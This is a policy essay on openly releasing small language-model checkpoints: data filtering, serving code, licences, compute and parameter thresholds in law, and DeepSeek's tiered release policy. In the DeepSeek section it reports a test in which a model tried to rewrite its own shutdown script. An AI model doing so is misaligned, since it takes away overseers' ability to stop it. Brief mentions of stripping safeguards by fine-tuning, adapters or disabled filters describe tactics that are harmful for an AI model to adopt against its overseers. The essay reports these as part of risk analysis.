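The slowdown is how many times more compute a model trained on filtered data needs to reach the same loss on medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with the stricter form of token filtering and about 30 with document filtering. The token-filtered model also scored close to chance on two medical exams, and its answers to health questions were at least ten times less correct. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with the milder form of token filtering named bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

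### Why the smallest models gained least

Token and document filtering both had less effect on smaller models across the whole series, which ran from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford's plot shows the smallest slowdown for the 61-million-parameter model, but they don't give a number. That model is a close relative of the scaling-study checkpoints and uses the same vocabulary, so the result probably applies to them fairly well.

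The explanation may simply be that a small model learns little medicine in the first place. The 7,000-fold figure helps to show this. Rathi and Radford increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. A model with 7,000 times less compute therefore has about 84 times fewer parameters:

$$\frac{1{,}816\ \text{million}}{\sqrt{7{,}000}} \approx 22\ \text{million}$$

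The best filter in the study made a 1.8-billion-parameter model about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered 22-million-parameter model would be. The 22-million figure is extrapolated below the sizes trained in the study, and the larger model would still write better English. Even so, a small checkpoint already has roughly as little knowledge of the filtered subject as a model many times its size has after token filtering.

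There is also less evidence about the filter's effect on the smaller models. They were too weak for the medical exams, so the only measure of the effect is how well they predict medical text. A slightly higher loss on that text is weak evidence of whether anyone could get useful advice from the model.

Aggressive filtering may harm a small model more than a large one. Rathi and Radford found that a classifier set to remove anything suspicious can work well if the model is large enough to learn what it needs from the remaining text. A small model learns less from each document and has more trouble compensating for the text that was removed.

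Small models were more useful for doing the filtering. A 65-million-parameter model trained on educational web pages labelled medical tokens slightly better than a general 395-million-parameter model, with F-scores of 0.81 and 0.79 respectively. A pair of 61-million-parameter models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, reached 0.83. The final classifier was larger, but these results are a good argument for research on small models, because such models can help make large ones safer.

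### Filtering a model that can hack

Developers of very large models have more to gain from filtering. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company removed material on cyberattacks from its training data. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

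The filter raised the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but the model still succeeded at about four out of five. Hacking is hard to separate from ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem. Even an imperfect filter may be worthwhile on a model this capable, but a 50-million-parameter model that struggles to write a working program has almost no hacking ability for the same filter to remove.

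### What it takes to run a checkpoint

To generate text from a checkpoint, a person needs the parameters, a description of the network, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and code to run the network. Kricheli and colleagues published the parameters and documented the network's dimensions. The network follows the design of LLaMA, a well-known family of models from Meta, and uses a free tokenizer from OpenAI.

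The code then has to do three things:

1. Turn the prompt into tokens.
2. Run the tokens through the network to get a probability for every possible next token.
3. Pick a token according to those probabilities, add it to the text and go back to step 2.

Only the second step is complicated, and the published training code already contains it, because training means making these predictions and correcting them. The other two steps take about a dozen lines of code. Free libraries such as Hugging Face's Transformers and llama.cpp can do all three steps for models of this design. A user may first have to rename the parameters to match what the library expects, which might take an hour or two by hand and much less with a coding assistant.

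Hardware is no obstacle either, because a laptop or phone can easily run the 76.5-million-parameter model. At four bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 306 megabytes, and it needs around 150 million operations per token.

Withholding code would be a stronger barrier for an unusual network that no library supports. But the NeurIPS checklist calls for a clear and full description of any new architecture a paper proposes, so that others can reproduce the work. A misuser with some programming skill could write the missing code from that description.

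In industry, "serving" a model includes generating text, handling many users at once, recording what they ask and filtering out harmful requests. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the logging or the filter, and Casper and colleagues call such external filters trivial to disable. Adding a content filter to the published code would therefore protect only people who chose to keep it on.

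Kricheli and colleagues describe their code accurately and do not claim to be withholding a finished serving program. Their description would be misleading only if readers took it as evidence of a barrier to using the model.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, is one technical safeguard that might suit models of this size. A developer could publish an encrypted model and remain the only one able to encrypt prompts for it. Casper and colleagues note that current software can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, which is the size of a small checkpoint. But researchers could not inspect the parameters of an encrypted model, so encryption would defeat the purpose of most small releases.

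### Licences, access forms and documentation

Kricheli and colleagues released their checkpoints and code under version 2 of the GNU General Public License, a common free-software licence. The licence is not a safeguard against misuse, because it does not restrict what anyone does with the software. It sets conditions for people who pass on copies or modified versions, and one of those conditions is that they may not add further restrictions.

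Other licences prohibit particular uses, such as fraud or harassment, but they are hard to enforce. The developer would have to notice the misuse, work out which model produced the text and find the person responsible. Casper and colleagues describe methods for recognising a model or its modified descendants from the parameters, which could help with enforcement. However, these methods need access to the suspected model, which a spammer is unlikely to publish.

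An access form, or gated download, requires users to give some information before they can download the files. If approval is automatic, a misuser can enter a false name. Human review of each request is a stronger check, but it protects the model only until someone with access shares a copy elsewhere. The form does give the developer a list of people to contact if a problem is found, though they could ignore the message.

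O'Brien and colleagues more sensibly restricted their data. They published their models openly but withheld the documents they had filtered out, and only registered users can access the collection of hazardous papers they used. Their models were weaker than other open models of the same size, while the documents would have saved a misuser the work of finding them. By the same reasoning, someone releasing a small checkpoint could worry more about an unusual training set than about the model.

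Casper and colleagues list documentation as a non-technical measure, along with usage policies and user identity checks. They exclude such measures from their analysis, so their paper provides no evidence of how well such measures work.

### The case for weak barriers

A reasonable defence of all these measures is that most people who download a model are not criminals, though some are careless or in a hurry. If the developers state on the download page that the model exists only to measure loss, and provide no ready-made chat program, a student who wants a homework helper will probably choose something else, because even a small inconvenience can put people off when a better option is easy to get.

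People who want to misuse a model are harder to discourage. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to remove their safeguards. This suggests that many users are willing to do far more work than running a checkpoint requires. Warnings can also get lost, because open models are often modified and re-uploaded several times, and the final user may never see the original page.

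A clear statement of purpose might also help a hosting site or another researcher recognise inappropriate use. Nobody seems to have tested how often this happens with small models, but the statement takes so little effort to write that it would be worth including even if it rarely helped.

### What is worth doing at this size

The most useful improvement would be to replace "prefiltered" with a sentence or two on what the filters removed. The scaling study could say that its collections were cleaned to varying degrees, that C4 excludes pages with obscene words, and that nobody removed hazardous biology from the academic papers.

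They could also search each collection with a keyword list like the one in *Deep Ignorance* and report the share of documents it flags. The search needs only ordinary processors, and a random sample would be enough. The share would probably be much higher for peS2o than for C4. Many flagged papers would be harmless, so the share would show roughly where to look but would not measure danger.

Removing the flagged text and training on the rest is harder to justify. Filtering took less than 1% of training compute for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, but the share is much larger for small models. Preparation alone, which included having large models label and rewrite examples, took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 260 times as many as training the largest scaling-study model. Running the classifier took about 140 million operations per token of pretraining text, nearly half the number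 needed to train a 50-million-parameter model on that token once.

Filtering would still cost only a few hundred dollars, and a project could reuse an existing filter or spread the cost over many models. The bigger drawback is that a model trained on its own filtered version of C4 would be harder to compare with others, since researchers use standard collections to keep results comparable. For a general model this small, the benefit of filtering is too slight to make up for that.

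Specialised training text calls for more caution. Anyone who trains a small model entirely on virology papers or malicious code should filter the text or think hard about whether to publish the model. A model trained on private records needs separate checks for memorised personal data.

Developers of small checkpoints may as well publish a short serving script that generates text. It gives a misuser almost no help, and it lets a reviewer see in a few minutes what the largest model writes.

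## Where a threshold for open release should lie

A developer may publish a model above a release threshold only under restrictions or with extra duties. Lawmakers and companies have based such thresholds on parameter count, training compute, measured ability, and comparison with models that people can already download. General text models of 5 to 100 million parameters fall below all the main thresholds. Small specialised models are the harder case, because nearly all of them fall below a threshold based on size or compute.

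| Basis of the line | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | "Tens of billions" in a US order of 2023 | Large models, before anyone tests them | Smaller models with better training |
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations in EU law | Expensive models, even before training starts | Cheap specialised models |
| Measured ability | Real help for amateurs with biological weapons | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |
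| Comparison with available models | DeepSeek's three tiers | Models that add a new danger | Harm that existing models already make possible |

### Lines drawn by parameters

The best-known parameter threshold was in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which defined a "dual-use foundation model" as having at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to be trained on broad data, be useful in many contexts, and perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

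If "tens of billions" meant 10 billion or more, the largest scaling-study checkpoint was 130 times too small to meet the definition. But the definition also excluded the 7-billion-parameter models that Puri cites as politically persuasive, because a model had to meet every condition, including the one on size.

The introductory notes to the European Union's AI Act give a lower and looser figure, treating a billion parameters, together with a large amount of training data, as a sign that a model is "general-purpose". The largest scaling-study checkpoint has about a thirteenth as many parameters.

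A threshold based on parameter count is easy to apply, since anyone can count the parameters in a published file. But it goes out of date as developers make small models more capable.

### Lines drawn by compute

Most current AI laws use training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts.

| Rule | Line, in operations | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, most models | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
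| US order of 2023, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | Applied from August 2025 |
| EU, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, incident reports and security | Applied from August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A public report on each new model, with more duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Took effect in January 2026 |
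| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of January 2027 |

None of these lines by itself forbids a developer to publish weights.

The EU's lower threshold is an indicative one from guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025. The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. A model above the threshold can fall outside the rules if it does only one narrow job, and a model below it can be covered if it is unusually general. The upper threshold is also flexible, because the Commission can add a model trained with less compute to the systemic-risk group if, for example, its abilities or number of users justify it.

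Under the EU AI Act, developers don't have to prepare the usual technical documentation for a model if its licence is free and its weights and architecture are public. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act also excludes models developed solely for scientific research, which may include the scaling-study checkpoints.

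### How far below the lines small checkpoints are

The largest run in the scaling study trained 76.5 million parameters on about 535 million tokens, three times over:

$$C = 6 \times (76.5\times10^{6}) \times (3 \times 535\times10^{6}) \approx 7.4\times10^{17}$$

The EU's lower threshold, 10²³ operations, is about 136,000 times the compute used by the largest of the 1,900 models, and the threshold in California and New York is about 136 million times that compute. Even if all 1,900 models had used as much compute as the largest, the total would be 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, about a seventieth of the EU's lower threshold.

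To reach 10²³ operations, a model with 50 million parameters would need

$$D = \frac{10^{23}}{6 \times (5\times10^{7})} \approx 3.3\times10^{14}\ \text{tokens}$$

or about 330 trillion. That is nine times the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reports for its Qwen3 models, and more than 1,800 times what Monad trained on.

A rented H100 chip would take about eight years to perform 10²³ operations and would cost roughly $240,000, compared with 73 cents for the spammer's 50-million-parameter model. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would cost about $240 million.

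These distances depend on the amount of training data as well as model size, so they don't hold for every small model. Qwen3-0.6B has only eight times as many parameters as the largest scaling-study checkpoint, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, just over the EU's lower threshold. A 100-million-parameter model trained on the same data would reach about a fifth of that threshold. Nobody seems to have trained a model that small on so much data, and the extra training would improve it less and less, but a developer with a large budget could do it.

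The US order's lower threshold for biological models was probably still too high to catch every model of interest. Evo, one of the models used to design viruses that infect bacteria, has about 7 billion parameters and was originally trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 1.3 × 10²² operations, about an eighth of the threshold. Those viruses don't infect people, but a model's training compute doesn't show whether it could help design viruses that do.

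### Whether a teacher's compute counts

Many small models learn from text that a larger model wrote, so a developer could keep the small model's own training compute low by shifting the compute-intensive work to the larger model. The introductory notes to the EU's AI Act partly address this by counting the compute spent on synthetic data and fine-tuning towards a model's total, but they do not make clear whether it matters who generated the data.

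Cosmopedia, one of the five collections in the scaling study, shows how much difference this can make. Mixtral, the model that wrote it, uses about 13 billion parameters for each token. Writing 535 million tokens would therefore take about

$$2 \times (13\times10^{9}) \times (535\times10^{6}) \approx 1.4\times10^{19}$$

operations, some 19 times as many as training the largest checkpoint on them. (The factor is 2 instead of 6 because Mixtral isn't learning here.) The combined total is still nearly 7,000 times below 10²³. Counting all 25 billion or so tokens in Cosmopedia would leave it about 150 times below.

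The answer changes if the teacher's training compute also counts. A model the size of Mixtral crosses 10²³ operations after about 1.3 trillion tokens, which is a short training run by current standards. Almost any small model with a modern teacher would then be over the threshold, including a TinyStories model that writes children's stories. This seems a bad way to count, because the small model acquires only a tiny part of the teacher's knowledge.

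California's law counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but doesn't mention synthetic data. The version of New York's bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this more directly. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. No small checkpoint, not even Monad, comes near that figure.

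### Lines drawn by measured ability

A threshold based on what a model can do is the easiest to justify, because it refers to the harm itself. Biden's executive order on AI included one alongside its parameter threshold. One example of a qualifying ability was making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons.

Many people who generally favour open models would still withhold one that gave amateurs that kind of help. The developer has to assume that the worst user will have access to everything the model can do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in July 2026 that biology may favour attackers. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with common materials, while defending against it could take years. On this view, the existence of another free model that already gives such help is not enough to justify a release, because a second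 one makes the danger harder to contain.

Tests should determine whether current models cross that line, and Amodei wants such tests to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Judging by Hong and colleagues' trial with much larger models, a small checkpoint is far below the line.

Ability is hard to measure well in practice. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes for open weights, and most met none. When the large models are tested so little, requiring somebody to test 1,900 tiny ones would be hard to defend.

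Tests can also measure whether a model answers a dangerous request rather than whether the answer would work. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, recounts that a researcher asked an open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and got an answer, but does not say whether it would have worked. A 50-million-parameter base model would also produce some text in response. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) similarly reports that US government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

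Refusal rates are a poor threshold for small base models, which would fail a refusal test without being dangerous. They are more useful to a regulator when a model is able to help with harmful requests.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

Comparing a new model with those already available avoids some of these problems, because a developer only has to show that the new model is weaker. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open models, published a policy based on this idea. A day later, the Chinese news article *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) reported that the document had disappeared from the company's website, though users had saved copies. The article gives no reason for the removal, so the policy may still change.

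DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open model and with the leading closed ones. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. The fullest account of the tiers is by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*:

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
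|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The ordinary risk assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of how close the risk is to the company's red lines, mitigations, tests without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis documents a sufficient safety margin |

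A red line here is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. For L2 models, the company prefers mitigations that still work after release and considers publishing in stages.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that every candidate for open release must be tested without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers. In an outside evaluation described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

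A general text model with 50 million parameters would be L1 in every area. It contains far less biological knowledge than the strongest open models, writes weaker arguments, can hardly program and can't carry out a long plan. A comparison with Qwen3-0.6B, which runs on a phone, would be enough to show this, so the developer would not need to test the strongest open model.

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) uses a similar comparison, but only to decide whether its security commitment applies. A systemic-risk model is exempt from that commitment if a more capable model is already available to download, since a thief could download the better model instead of stealing the weights. Small checkpoints are far below the level at which the code applies.

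Comparison with existing open models has two weaknesses. The first is drift, because each new open model raises the level that the next one may reach without extra checks. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticised an earlier developer's approach to release as "based on a moving target", set by internal frameworks without outside oversight. According to 程, DeepSeek records a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, which might expose this drift. However, ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers and does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. Drift hardly matters for checkpoints as weak as those in the scaling study.

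The second weakness is that a comparison covers only the dangers on its list. DeepSeek's four areas don't include leaks of personal data, malicious code hidden in a model file, or small-scale fraud by one person. An L1 rating therefore doesn't measure the risk that a small model trained on hospital records will leak patient data.

### What the tiers imply for specialised models

DeepSeek judges each area separately because a model with a mediocre average can still lead in one area. Small specialised models pose this problem, so the method is more useful for them than any count of parameters or operations.

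A password-guessing network with 15 million parameters would fail every general hacking test because it can't read a question, but it may be the best free tool for guessing passwords. It would be L1 if DeepSeek compared it with open models on general hacking tests, but on password guessing it could be L2 or higher and would need the extra analysis. Password guessing is the right basis for comparison, and using it wouldn't necessarily prevent release, because password meters also rely on good guessers.

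A molecule generator tuned to propose toxic compounds would raise the same question with higher stakes. It couldn't answer multiple-choice questions about chemistry, so its developer would have to compare it with other molecule generators. If no public generator had been tuned that way, the comparison would give no support for releasing the model. But an ordinary 8-million-parameter protein model does worse than larger public models in the same family and would probably be L1.

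The tiers ought to work this way for such models, though DeepSeek may never have to apply them like this because it mainly makes general models. Another laboratory using the method would need to choose the task before choosing the models to compare.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

The political argument over open release is about models thousands of times larger than small checkpoints, but a badly worded rule on "open-weight models" could cover every size.

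*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, advised the government to build up its ability to monitor risks but not to restrict open weights immediately, even for the largest systems. If the evidence did not justify restricting the largest models, it did not justify restricting small ones either, and monitoring small ones would be an odd use of the budget.

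Two years later, after Moonshot had released its very large open model Kimi K3, US officials considered restrictions on Chinese models. The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), dated 24 July, urged them to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It admits that developers cannot control weights once they are published, but argues that defenders need capable models too and that rules should address demonstrated harms. More than 270 organisations, including Nvidia, Google and Meta, had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). EleutherAI, whose Pythia models are the best-known small checkpoints, also signed.

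Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, was blunter than the letter. Asked about Chinese models, he told Axios that excellent open models "should be used" (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The two companies' positions lead to the same conclusion for small checkpoints, since these models have no dangerous capability for attackers or defenders to gain.

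Amodei also mentions industry proposals to test the most capable models and entirely exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. This is the closest thing in the debate to an exemption for small checkpoints. An exemption based on the model would be safer than one based on the developer, since university researchers were among those who designed the new viruses.

A related question is whether open models should go through the same review as closed ones. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary evaluation process for advanced models, and EconoTimes reports that the relevant section does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release. MacCarthy says the programme apparently leaves out open models and thinks this is a mistake, because publishing a model's weights doesn't make its ordinary use safer. MacCarthy would also ban models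 that fail a mandatory review. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules which penalise open models would favour closed ones and leave leadership in open models to other countries. Both can be right about large models if open and closed models face the same tests. The programme is for highly capable models, so it would not cover a 50-million-parameter checkpoint even if it included open models.

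The *Just Security* article, by a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, rejects both a ban on Chinese models and the view that they are harmless. It calls for more evidence about the models' risks and for action against China's AI developers, whom it accuses of smuggling chips and copying American models. Training small checkpoints doesn't require smuggled chips, and they give no country an advantage. A restriction by country of origin would still cover a Chinese student's 20-million-parameter model but not an identical one from Ohio.

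It is also unclear whether restrictions can work. R Street's *Model Panic* questions whether closing off one provider controls an ability or only determines who gets it easily. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a June 2026 order that required Anthropic to have a licence before any foreigner could use two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Nobody can switch off a published file, and Khawam argues that export controls on such files work only at the right chokepoints.

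A government might be able to restrict access to a trillion-parameter model by controlling the supply of advanced chips or the few companies able to host it. A small checkpoint runs on ordinary computers, so a government would have to control those to restrict access to it.

Proposals for tiered release would let developers publish low-risk models freely and require more testing, staged access or approval as the danger rises, rather than limiting the choice to open or closed. DeepSeek's policy is one example. Any sensible version would put small text models in the lowest tier, with the same conditions as other research files. For these models, it matters most whether that tier requires paperwork and how a model qualifies for it.

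### Whether to exempt small models explicitly

An exemption for small checkpoints would change almost nothing in the laws above, because their thresholds are already far above this size. It would be more useful in rules that have no lower limit. The NeurIPS question on safeguards is one such rule, and a university's release policy or a future law on "open-weight models" could easily be another. An exemption would spare researchers some pointless work and let reviewers spend their time on other papers.

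Exempting all models under 100 million parameters based on size alone would be unsound. It would allow the open release of password guessers, toxic-molecule generators and models trained on patient records. It would also create a loophole for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change how a larger model behaves. An adapter with 50 million parameters might remove the safeguards from a model with 70 billion, so any threshold should apply to the size of the complete model.

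A sound exemption could apply to a model that meets four conditions:

1. It is a general text model with fewer than 100 million parameters, and it works without a larger one.
2. Its own training took less than 10²¹ operations.
3. Its training text was public and contained no private records.
4. Nobody trained it specially for a hazardous task or on a hazardous subject.

The compute limit is a judgment call. At 10²¹ operations, it would still allow a model with 100 million parameters to train on about 1.7 trillion tokens, and Monad, at about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, is well under it. The limit would exclude a small model trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 was, because there is no evidence yet about small models trained on that much data. Counting the teacher's compute seems unnecessary, because the parameter limit already restricts how much a small model can learn from a teacher.

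Models below the limits should be exempt from dangerous-capability tests, access controls and review boards. Their developers should still include a sentence on the training data and use a safe file format, since these take almost no effort and address risks that have little to do with model size. Whoever sets the limits should check them every year or two by testing the best models just below them. If a 90-million-parameter model could hold a convincing conversation with a fraud victim, they would have to lower the limit.
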